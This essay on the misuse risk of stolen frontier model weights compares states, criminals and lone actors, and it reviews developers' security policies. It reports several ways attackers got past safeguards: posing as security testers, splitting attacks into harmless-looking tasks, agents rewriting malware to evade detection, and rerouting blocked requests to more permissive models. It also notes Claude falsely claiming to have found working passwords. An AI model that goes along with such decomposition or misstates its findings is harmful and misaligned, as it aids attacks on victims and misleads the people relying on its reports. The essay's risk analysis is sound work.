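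Nobody knows how these effects balance in a real weapons programme. Anthropic couldn't test in a laboratory whether the biological designs would work, and it expects models to do worse in real settings than in well-defined tests. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the assessment depends on labour-intensive exercises. Such exercises are hard to run with enough people to give precise results. The finding that well-resourced teams would gain significantly is an informed judgement, and nobody has reliably quantified the gain.

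### Hackers' gains

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, because the work takes place on computers. Novice hackers therefore don't face the same obstacle as novices in a laboratory.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes uplift in hacking in terms of speed, scale and depth. It concludes that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools that used to separate state operations from individual hackers. A hacktivist with stolen access keys, several criminals who hacked for money and a state espionage operator each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic thinks these campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier.

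Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes other operators, including undergraduates at a Chinese university, who had Claude search for software flaws around the clock. One of their workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in a month.

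States gained as well. An operator whom Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected his malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. Detection normally forces attackers to spend time building new tools, and the agents saved him much of that time. A state service that could already break into these targets may gain mainly by doing so more often and with fewer people.

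These cases show what attackers did with AI, but not what they could have done without it. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and says they aren't typical. The comparison with a year earlier is its analysts' judgement, made without a control group.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

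An attacker's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The highest-risk attackers stood out more for what they asked the model to do than for their skill, especially when they asked for help inside networks they had already entered. These findings are evidence that unskilled people can be involved in serious attacks. They can't show which class gains most from the model, because the score measures how worrying a case is, not how much better the attacker did with the model.

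The suspected state-sponsored group behind an espionage campaign in 2025 received the maximum score of 100. It used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk attackers, but it had built software that let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out largely on its own. According to Anthropic, free attack tools now do much of the same job for anyone who downloads them, so skill in building such software may give states less of an advantage.

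Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understates what these attackers do.

All of these hackers used hosted models, so none of them needed to steal weights. What criminals can already do with hosted models is part of their baseline, and a theft would add whatever a stronger model without safeguards let them do beyond that. For example, Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, has the same weights, but its filters block the hacking requests they detect or pass them to the older Opus 4.8. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5's abilities, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is far better than Opus 4.8 at developing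 exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws.

### What makes a state's gain smaller or larger

Uplift from a stolen model can vary a great deal even among top state services. A state with good weapons scientists and hackers needs a model's knowledge less. If it also has its own model, the stolen one adds only the difference in capability between the two. That difference could be small for a state whose companies build models close to the frontier, but large for one with an excellent intelligence service and no strong AI industry.

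Open-weight models, which anyone can download, raise what every state can do without theft. Zhang cites a 2025 estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that these models were six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Suppose the gap is nine months and a state steals a model three months after the developer finishes it. The state then has about six months before an open model catches up. That lead could matter a lot to hackers, who can use a newly discovered flaw within hours, but it might matter little to a weapons programme that takes years.

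The gap in dangerous abilities may differ from the gap in general ability. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. A state that stole the closed model then might have gained almost nothing on such questions. Closed models have improved since, so this result is little evidence about Mythos 5.

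Computing power increases what a state gains from a stolen model because the state can run the model on the same problem many times. If each independent attempt has a 3% chance of solving the problem, five attempts have about a 14% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have about a 95% chance. But the attacker still has to identify which attempt worked. A state with laboratories and test networks can check many candidates, while a lone actor might have to choose one without testing it.

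The results of those checks can also improve the model's next attempts. Anthropic had Mythos 5 design RNA sequences from limited experimental data. When Anthropic reran the task with more computing time and eight scored reports of earlier attempts by Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 improved on almost every measure. A state could supply its own experimental results in the same way, including secret results that no public model was trained on.

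A state also has people who can remove the model's refusals and train it further on private data, such as records of past weapons work or the code of its hacking tools. Anthropic has found that getting the best scientific work from a model, even without retraining it, usually takes scientific expertise, experience with language models and repeated attempts. States can bring these together more easily than criminals or lone actors can.

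These advantages would help a state most if it can carry out a plan but still needs better designs. In the invented example, each percentage point added to the chance of a sound plan raises the programme's overall chance of success by 0.8 points and the novice's by only 0.01 points. No public trial shows how large the effect would be in practice. The largest teams in Anthropic's exercises had three people, so they don't closely resemble a state programme with hundreds of staff and years to work.

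### Which attacker developers have in mind

An uplift figure means little unless it comes with a description of the attacker. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang examined the safety policies that twelve frontier developers had published by 21 April 2026. He collected every description of the attackers who might misuse a model for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

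Most of the descriptions of attackers are vague. For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon refers to "a non-subject matter expert" and Google DeepMind to "low to medium resourced actors". Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled, medium-skilled and expert attackers, and gives a PhD in a related field as an example of expertise. Anthropic describes several kinds of attacker for these weapons but none for hacking. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe any attacker in either area. Magic, a small developer, gives the most specific description. Its policy describes a hacker with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months to spend and $1 million worth of computing.

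Developers can also use "non-expert" for very different people. In the chemical part of its card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls an exercise with PhD chemists "non-expert", presumably because the chemists didn't specialise in weapons. Amazon's non-expert might have no background in chemistry. If both developers reported that a model doubled a non-expert's chance of success, the two results would be hard to compare, because each would be, in Zhang's words, "a delta against a different zero".

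He proposes that developers describe the attacker with six attributes before they run a test. Each attribute has four or five levels.

| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use, host and modify AI models | Writes prompts in existing products | Makes breakthroughs in what AI can do |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the weapon or in hacking, apart from what AI provides | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery and new ideas |
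| Organisational capacity | How people divide and coordinate the work | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more people that preserves its knowledge |
| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities the attacker already has | Publicly available resources | Large facilities that can operate for long periods |
| Financial capacity | Money available | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
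| Time horizon | Time available | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

The attributes can vary independently. Zhang gives the example of a small extremist cell that has little money or equipment but considerable knowledge and time. A test on uninformed volunteers with two days to work would underestimate what that cell could do with a model. The attributes also show which part of a baseline a model might improve, since it can supply missing knowledge but not a laboratory.

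The scale is too coarse for top states. An operation with $11 million and one with RAND's OC5 budget of up to $1 billion both get the highest financial level. The highest level for time likewise covers both a seven-month project and a decade-long one. Zhang designed the scheme mainly for developers who are deciding whether to publish a model's weights and so have to consider every possible attacker. For theft, where the strongest states matter most, an assessor would need finer levels at the top and a separate entry for the models the attacker already has.

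## What states, criminals and lone actors would want to do with a model

Zhang's six attributes describe what attackers can do, not what they want. Two groups with the same money, staff and time might use a stolen model for very different purposes. Anthropic reviewed the hacking operations it had disrupted up to August 2026 and concluded that intent now distinguishes state-backed hackers from criminals and activists better than sophistication does.

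"Intent" can mean wanting the model, wanting to cause a particular harm, or being willing to accept the consequences. Most intelligence services would probably like to have a frontier model. Far fewer governments want to kill thousands of people, and one that did might still be too afraid of retaliation to try.

Suppose a state has stolen a model. There is a 2% chance that it will want to kill many thousands of people in the next ten years, and a 5% chance that it would accept the consequences if it did. The chance of an attempt is then 0.1%. For a doomsday cult with the same model, the two figures might be 100% and 90%, which would make the chance of an attempt 90%. (All these figures are invented.)

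### Why a state would steal a model

An intelligence service could use a stolen model, without the developer watching, to sort intercepted messages or find ways into foreign networks. The armed forces could use it to prepare attacks on an enemy's power grid, and the police could use it to monitor citizens. Hosted models can do some of this work, but the developer may notice and close the account.

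Anthropic's cases suggest that some states already want models that no developer can switch off. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the system runs on local models and kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant. A military researcher in China used Claude to build targeting software and connected it to a model on an internal network. Anthropic doesn't suggest that anyone had stolen these local models, but a stolen frontier model would give a state the same independence and probably more ability.

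A state might also steal a model to catch up in AI. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?* argues that the weights alone would help less than one might expect, because they reveal the model's architecture but few of the methods used to train it. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that can speed up AI research. If such a model made researchers five times as productive, a country that was behind could use it to overtake its rivals.

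Banerjee doubts that a state could make much money by selling public access to a stolen model. Russia, for example, has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price.

Finally, a state could search the stolen model for weaknesses. American agencies use Claude for national security work, so a rival would want to know which inputs make it give wrong answers or reveal secrets. Someone with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output, and can run millions of tests without the developer noticing. The results would be less useful if the agencies' version differed much from the stolen one.

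A state could have all of these reasons to steal a model without wanting to use it for mass killing.

### What state-backed users have done with hosted models

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. This is apparently the group that received the maximum risk score in Guru, Moix and Klein's study. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

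The operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they divided each attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person then needed only 5 to 20 minutes to review the results and approve what to take. But Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims.

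The campaign is good evidence that the group wanted intelligence. It had Claude sort stolen data by its value to spies, and it seems to have passed its access to other teams once it had collected what it needed. Anthropic doesn't report any attempt to destroy systems, but the same access could be used for sabotage later, so the campaign is weak evidence that the group's sponsor would never want to do damage.

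Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of state-linked activity.

| User | Link to a state, according to Anthropic | What the user wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russian-speaking hackers | Consistent with Russian state espionage | Emails of officials and diplomats, and drone technology, mostly from Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe |
| An operator interested in Uyghurs in Syria | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security (low confidence) | Informants who could report on Uyghur military units |
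| Two Iranian units with 16 accounts | Paramilitary and domestic security agencies (high confidence) | Tools to identify and monitor Iranians |
| The consultant in Mali | Probably working with the state intelligence service | A system to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| An operator with about 300 fake influencer accounts | Officials of the United Arab Emirates (high confidence) | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, including testimony written for UN sessions |
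| The military researcher in China | Linked to research institutions including the army's Academy of Military Sciences | Software for jamming radar and choosing air-defence targets, with a scenario set in Taiwan |
| A user who tracked the positions of US naval forces | Described only as linked to Iran | Handbooks for targeting US naval forces |

Most of these users wanted information or control over people. The two military projects could contribute to deaths in a war, but they were aimed at military targets. A state that would never release a pathogen may be willing to use a model to choose which radar station to bomb.

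Anthropic also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. One involved a grant application for research at a military institute into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests, but the platform the researchers used to reach Claude was later modified to send such requests to more permissive models.

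Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant to cause harm. The same research could help produce a vaccine or a weapon, and scientists may not know what their government plans to do with it. In a separate search covering 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts associated with institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases show that state-linked scientists want frontier models, but they are much weaker evidence that any government wants to use a biological weapon.

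A state would probably keep a secret biological weapons programme off an American company's servers, so we learn little from seeing no openly declared one among Claude's users.

### Why states hold back from mass killing

Fear of retaliation, possibly with nuclear weapons, is probably the strongest restraint on a state. This restraint depends on the victim finding out who was responsible, which could be difficult after a biological attack. Anthropic notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak.

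A contagious pathogen might also spread back to the attacker's own population. That risk is less of a restraint with anthrax, which rarely spreads between people, or with toxins, which don't spread at all.

Treaties also give states legal and diplomatic reasons not to pursue some weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check that they comply.

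The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research, according to Anthropic's summary of the history. The programme prepared smallpox and plague for use as weapons, although both can spread from person to person and so endangered the Soviet population too. There is no confirmed case of the state using these weapons in war.

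In April 1979, the programme accidentally killed at least 66 Soviet citizens when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

Retaliation deters a state from using a weapon, but it doesn't prevent accidents. To use invented rates, a weapons programme with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has about an 18% chance of at least one in 20 years. If a stolen model led the programme to handle more dangerous pathogens and the annual chance rose to 2%, the 20-year chance would be about 33%. A state with no wish to attack anyone could still cause a disaster with a model's help.

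The U.S. State Department (2025), which reports each year on countries' compliance with arms control agreements, has made more recent allegations about state programmes. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025) quotes the department's assessment that North Korea has a national offensive programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the department also raised concerns about research in Russia and Iran, and said that China's military continued biological and toxin research with possible military uses in 2024 and was using AI in this work.

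These allegations have varied in strength. The Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, reported that the State Department accused Russia in 2005 of maintaining an offensive programme. In 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the department said only that it couldn't conclude that Russia had met its obligation to destroy its old programme or convert it to peaceful use. The department also thought in 2019 that Iran had not abandoned its intention to do offensive research.

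Outsiders can't easily check these claims, and the accused governments dispute some of them. Russia dismissed one of the department's earlier reports as "information noise", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The US government has also been wrong about biological weapons before. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, inspectors found none of the stockpiles it had said were there.

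If the department is right about North Korea, a state has had biological weapons capabilities for about 60 years without any known mass-casualty biological attack. This is evidence that possessing these weapons is very different from using them, but it doesn't prove that the chance of use is tiny. Even if the chance of an attack were 5% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of 60 years without one.

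Some states have used chemical or biological weapons, mostly against people who couldn't respond in kind. Japan spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, killing thousands of people and by some estimates far more. It reportedly infected many of its own soldiers too. Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurds with them in Halabja in 1988. But in 1991 it didn't use its chemical or biological weapons against the American-led coalition, which had threatened severe retaliation. Historians disagree about how much the threat contributed, but the contrast suggests that Iraq's restraint depended on the enemy it faced.

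War can weaken all of these restraints. A government already under attack has less to fear from retaliation, and leaders who expect to lose power may stop caring about their country's reputation. The Arms Control Association reports a US finding that Russia repeatedly used riot control agents, such as tear gas, as a method of warfare in Ukraine. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids this, although police may use the same substances. Tear gas is very far from a pandemic weapon, but Russia's use of it shows that a country at war may break a treaty it has signed. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reported that the State Department had found Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria in breach of their commitments under the convention.

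Averaging a state's risk over peace and war can be misleading. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state has a 2% chance of being in a desperate war in a given year, and that its chance of using a mass-casualty weapon is 5% in such a year and 0.01% in any other. Its overall chance of use is about 0.11% a year, and about nine-tenths of that comes from the possibility of war. An assessor should give separate figures for years with and without such a war, because the risk could rise from 0.11% to 5% when one begins.

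### What criminals would do

Organised criminals usually want money, so they would probably use a stolen model for fraud, extortion and data theft, and to find ways into networks and sell that access to others. Mass killing would leave them with fewer victims who could pay, and would bring them far more attention from police and armed forces than fraud does.

At least one criminal group has tried hard to get access to an unreleased model. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that had previously hacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms, and had sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, with the stated goal of getting access to a pre-release Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. The group may not have wanted the model's weights,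 but the case is good evidence that criminals see frontier models as worth stealing.

Profit-seeking users can cause widespread harm even when each victim loses little. Anthropic found that an app studio in China had used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as entirely human. In two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. Criminals using a stolen model without safeguards could run the same business with no risk of a ban, though they would have to pay for the computing power.

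The profit motive makes criminals unlikely to kill many people deliberately, but it does much less to prevent them from causing harm by accident. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on the American company Colonial Pipeline led it to shut down a major fuel pipeline for several days, causing shortages. DarkSide, the group behind the attack, said it wanted to make money, not create problems for society. In 2026, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters claimed that they could control the current in an energy company's home car chargers. Attackers with that access might cause a fire or a power cut by mistake, even if they only wanted a ransom.

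### What lone actors and small groups would do

Lone actors have such varied motives that no single forecast fits them all. Many want to settle a grudge or advance a political cause without killing anyone. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 political and media organisations and related companies in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. The hacktivist then built a search engine for the personal details of people linked to a political movement. This could endanger many people, but it is a different kind of harm from a massacre.

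A few individuals and small groups attempt mass murder. Anthropic says in its February 2026 Risk Report that their motives vary and sometimes remain unknown. It adds that terrorists have rarely used chemical or biological weapons, and that casualties have been limited when they did.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known example of a group that wanted to do more harm than it was able to. Its leader predicted an apocalyptic war, and in the early 1990s the cult tried to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax. These attacks caused no known deaths, partly because the cult's anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult then turned to the nerve agent sarin and killed eight people with it in Matsumoto in 1994. In March 1995, members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure, and the members released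 it by puncturing plastic bags with umbrellas. A purer agent and a better method would probably have killed many more.

Aum had thousands of members, trained scientists and a lot of money, so it was closer to the well-resourced terrorists in RAND's OC3 than to a typical small group or a lone amateur. Its failure with biological weapons is strong evidence that money and determination aren't enough. A model might have corrected some of Aum's mistakes, but the laboratory trial with novices suggests that good advice doesn't guarantee competent work.

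Someone with better training can do more harm with fewer resources. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. His guilt remains disputed because a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax had come from.

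If the FBI was right, a state had given a lone actor the skills and materials that Aum lacked. But he may not have wanted to kill as many people as possible, because some of the letters identified the powder as anthrax or told the recipient to take penicillin. The worst case would combine Aum's intentions with a biodefence scientist's skills. Few people have both, but if a model gave more people the skills, some of them would already have the intentions.

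The restraints on states don't work well on such people. A cult has no cities to lose in a nuclear exchange, and prison can't deter an attacker who expects to die. A group that wants the world to end might even see it as an advantage that a pathogen can't be controlled.

### North Korea and hackers for hire

North Korea has the means of a state and also steals for money. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. An assessment that assigned spying to states and theft only to criminals would miss one of the largest thefts on record. If North Korea obtained a model, it would probably use the model for both spying and theft.

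Heavy sanctions leave North Korea with less to lose from further economic punishment, but its leaders still have reason to fear a military response. In 2017, attackers used the nerve agent VX to kill Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. The United States held North Korea responsible. The killing suggests that a government may use a banned weapon when the attack is too small to start a war, so North Korea's willingness to break one rule doesn't show that it would break all of them.

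Hackers for hire take on the aims of their customers. Anthropic found a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and changed its political position depending on who was paying. Anthropic found no evidence that a government directed the work. To predict what such a company would do with a stolen model, an assessor needs to know who its customers are and which jobs it would refuse. The assessor can infer little about the harm the company might cause from its desire for profit, because a customer may have much more harmful aims.

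Sometimes it is unclear whether an attacker has a customer at all. The Chinese-speaking group whose members included university students collected material that matched the priorities of state intelligence, and it scanned foreign government networks. But it carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims in China, and Anthropic hasn't attributed the group to a state. The members may have been working for the government, hoping to sell to it or building their careers. An assessor could assign a probability to each explanation instead of putting the group in a single class.

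### Why intentions matter even though they change

The main objection to relying on motives is that they can change faster than a developer can improve its security. A new leader or a war could make a cautious state reckless within days, while building a data centre that could keep that state out may take years. If the state already has the weights, better security won't get them back. On this view, developers and governments should plan for what attackers could do, regardless of their current motives.

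But a plan that ignored intentions entirely would treat different risks as equal. Britain and France have enough nuclear weapons to destroy many American cities, but the United States doesn't prepare for a British attack the way it prepares for a Russian one. Likewise, a state service that wants to read diplomats' emails would pose a very different danger from a cult that wants to end the world, even if both had the same model. Treating them alike would either exaggerate the danger from the state or understate the danger from the cult.

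Some parts of an attacker's motivation change more slowly than others. A government can revise its policy overnight, but it can't quickly protect its cities from retaliation or its people from a pandemic. Criminals will keep needing money. An assessor can give these lasting interests more weight than what leaders say, and use a wider range of estimates where the interests might change.

How far ahead to look depends on the decision. Current motives can be relied on fairly heavily when estimating the harm a stolen model will do in the next six months, but much less when designing a data centre that will hold models for ten years. For a copy that a state already has, the relevant period may be shorter, because open models could match it within a year or so, and a later change in the state's motives would then add little risk. This reasoning is weaker for weapons research, because a design that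 a state produces with the model this year could still be usable under a different government long after the model is obsolete.

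## The argument that those able to steal a model gain least from it

Some developers have argued that they don't need to protect a model against top states. In their view, the people who would gain most from a stolen model can't steal it, and the states that could steal it don't need it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The actors who would gain most from a stolen model cannot steal it.
2. The actors who can steal it would gain little.
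3. A thief will not pass the model on.
4. All of this will stay true for as long as the model is useful.

If the premises hold, theft by states adds little to the risk of misuse.

The extra harm to expect from a class of attacker is the chance that it gets the model multiplied by the extra harm it would do with it. The argument is that one of these factors is close to zero for every class. Suppose that lone actors have a 0.1% chance of getting a model and would do 100 units of extra harm with it, while a top state has an 80% chance and would do 1 unit. The expected harm is then 0.1 units from lone actors and 0.8 from the state. But a smaller state with excellent hackers and few weapons scientists might have a 20% chance of getting the model and do 40 units of harm. That comes to 8 units, about nine times as much as the other two combined. (All these figures are invented.)

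The argument works only if attackers who are good at stealing are also good at everything a model could help them with, but RAND's grades measure only the ability to steal. If the FBI is right that North Korea carried out the Bybit theft, the country's hackers are among the best thieves in the world. Yet North Korea has no frontier AI companies and may be short of other experts too.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for its security levels

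Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0 of the company's safety policy, clearly states the first premise. The company sets thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without protective measures, and recommends a minimum security level for each, using RAND's scale. A model reaches the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause severe additional harm.

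Google DeepMind acknowledged that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging, because some of these weapons are hard to defend against. It still recommended only SL2. The actors likely to gain most, it argued, were "unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. (Exfiltration here means copying the weights out of the developer's network.)

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1 (April 2026), the latest on the company's *Frontier Safety* web page, repeats this reasoning but raises the recommendation to a new "Security level 2+". The new level adds measures such as dedicated insider risk teams and exercises that simulate skilled hacking groups, to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Frontier Risk's newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the higher level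 but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

| What the model can do | Level in 2025 | Level in 2026 | Google DeepMind's reason for not going higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help low to medium resourced actors with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2 | 2+ | Those who would gain most are unlikely to manage a theft at the level of OC3 |
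| Give substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | 2 | 2+ | Automated defences and changes in society could limit the harm |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2 | 2+ | The harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially | 3 | 3 | The speed-up comes from whole systems of models and workflows, not from the weights alone |
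| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI | 4 | 4 | None given, but the whole field would have to adopt the level |

Only the first row depends on who can steal the model. For the other kinds of harm, Google DeepMind gives different reasons.

Even in the first row, the company doesn't claim that states would gain little. In 2026 it added a lower threshold for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm, and that threshold also concerns low to medium resourced actors. A model that helped a state design a new weapon, without helping anyone weaker, would cross neither threshold. The company could therefore apply both thresholds without ever testing the premise that states would gain little.

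The higher level also fits the reasoning poorly. Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders roughly match RAND's OC3, the grade the company thinks the main beneficiaries can't reach. The company may be worried about people who would steal a model to sell it, or about unusually well-funded terrorists, but it doesn't give either as a reason for the change.

### Why Anthropic's reason for excluding states changed

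Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for ASL-3 security to include "some defense against state-level attackers". In October 2024, the company stopped requiring ASL-3 to defend against state programmes that target it, or against about ten non-state groups with comparable means. Its reason was that these attackers would gain little from the model, and it said further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

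Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, called for protecting a model against theft by non-state attackers once it could significantly help people with basic technical training produce weapons. Anthropic would then assess whether the model needed the next level of protection, ASL-4.

The policy required ASL-4 for a model that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, for example by designing novel weapons, speeding up existing work, or greatly reducing technical barriers. A model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would need at least security against theft by states.

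This was a good way to use the argument, because a test could prove it wrong. If states turned out to gain a lot, they would no longer be excluded. But the tests had no threshold for hacking, which Anthropic put on a list of abilities to keep assessing, so a model could have made state hackers far more effective without bringing states into scope.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic still excluded much the same attackers but gave a different reason. It had previously said that it didn't need to stop them. Now it said that defending against them required security investments "beyond what we've currently achieved".

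If a developer excludes states from its security goals because a model would give them little uplift, the exclusion should end when the model becomes useful to them, but an exclusion made because defending against states is infeasible can continue however useful the model becomes. Infeasibility may be the more honest reason, but it doesn't offer any reassurance about what a state would do with the weights.

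The same Risk Report still relied partly on the claim of low uplift. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low because Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough to substantially help well-resourced programmes. In one exercise, experts with PhDs wrote instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, which contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of at least 1.8 would count as evidence against a dangerous level of ability.

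Anthropic was less sure in another statement from the same month, which Zhang cites. The company said it couldn't confidently rule out that Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that its current methods might soon be unable to give a clear answer. The two statements are compatible, because a company can think something unlikely without being able to rule it out. But in 2024 Anthropic had expected testing to confirm that states would gain little, and a test that can't rule out a gain doesn't confirm that.

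Four months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. It kept the exclusion in its August Risk Report. The reason it gave in 2024 is hard to reconcile with that finding, so Anthropic now has to justify the exclusion on grounds of feasibility.

### The two standards in Anthropic's current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, sets different standards for different model abilities. Each standard specifies which people must not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using either the developer's products or stolen weights. The policy separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic plans to do.

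| What the model can do | Who must not become more dangerous | Recommended security for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Significantly help moderately resourced expert teams to make novel ones | Any threat actors, including well-resourced and well-staffed ones | Roughly SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible governance regime | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and recommend ways to detect and respond to the threat |
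| Automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams | Any user or team, including those with the backing of top-tier states | Roughly SL4, with the same focus on attackers outside a credible regime | Explore ambitious ways to protect models against the world's best-resourced attackers |

Anthropic's standard for known weapons fits the argument that those able to steal a model gain least from it. That standard covers only whether individuals and small teams become more dangerous, so a state that stole the model and kept it to itself wouldn't matter under it. Anthropic rejects the argument for novel weapons and automated research, where its standards count a state thief as a danger in its own right.

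Anthropic's own plans fall short of the industry recommendations. Its plan for novel weapons doesn't include a promise to stop a state from taking the weights. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic expected that a model that substantially helped state programmes would need ASL-4. The 2026 policy only recommends the stronger security, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation alone. Its reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer, and a careful company might only fall behind if it paused while others continued.

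SL4 may also be too low for automated research, because it doesn't cover a leading state's top-priority operations. A model that could do the work of a large research team would be an obvious target for such operations. SL4 might still be enough if the most capable states had joined a credible safety regime, because Anthropic would then count only the attackers outside it.

### Known biological weapons

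For known biological weapons, the argument is strong. A state with experience like the Soviet Union's doesn't need a model to explain how to make them. Amateurs need the most help, and they are the easiest attackers for developers to keep out.

The main exceptions are attackers who would gain a lot from a model and have some ability to steal it. A modern group with Aum Shinrikyo's money might be able to hire or recruit skilled hackers. An insider at the developer might not need hackers. Few people have such access and also want to kill at random, but a theft by one of them could do more harm than a theft by a state that already has these weapons.

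Google DeepMind thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by its own staff. That may be true of most staff, but background checks are better at finding a criminal record than an intention someone is hiding.

States could also gain in ways that a test of knowledge would miss. Western governments learned much about the large Soviet programme from scientists who defected. If a model let a state do the same work with fewer people, the state would have fewer potential defectors and a better chance of hiding its programme. That gain is speculative, and the programme would still need laboratories and people to run them.

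The claim that states gain little also depends on whether one measures the gain as a ratio or in percentage points. The choice matters less for known weapons, because an experienced programme may have almost nothing left to gain on either measure.

### Novel biological and chemical weapons

Experience gives a weapons programme less of an advantage when nobody has made the weapon before. A state is also better placed than an amateur to use a model's help with such a weapon, because it has the laboratories and staff to test one design after another. An amateur who can't reliably produce a known pathogen is unlikely to produce a new one, however good the design. The actors who can steal the model may therefore be the ones who gain most from it.

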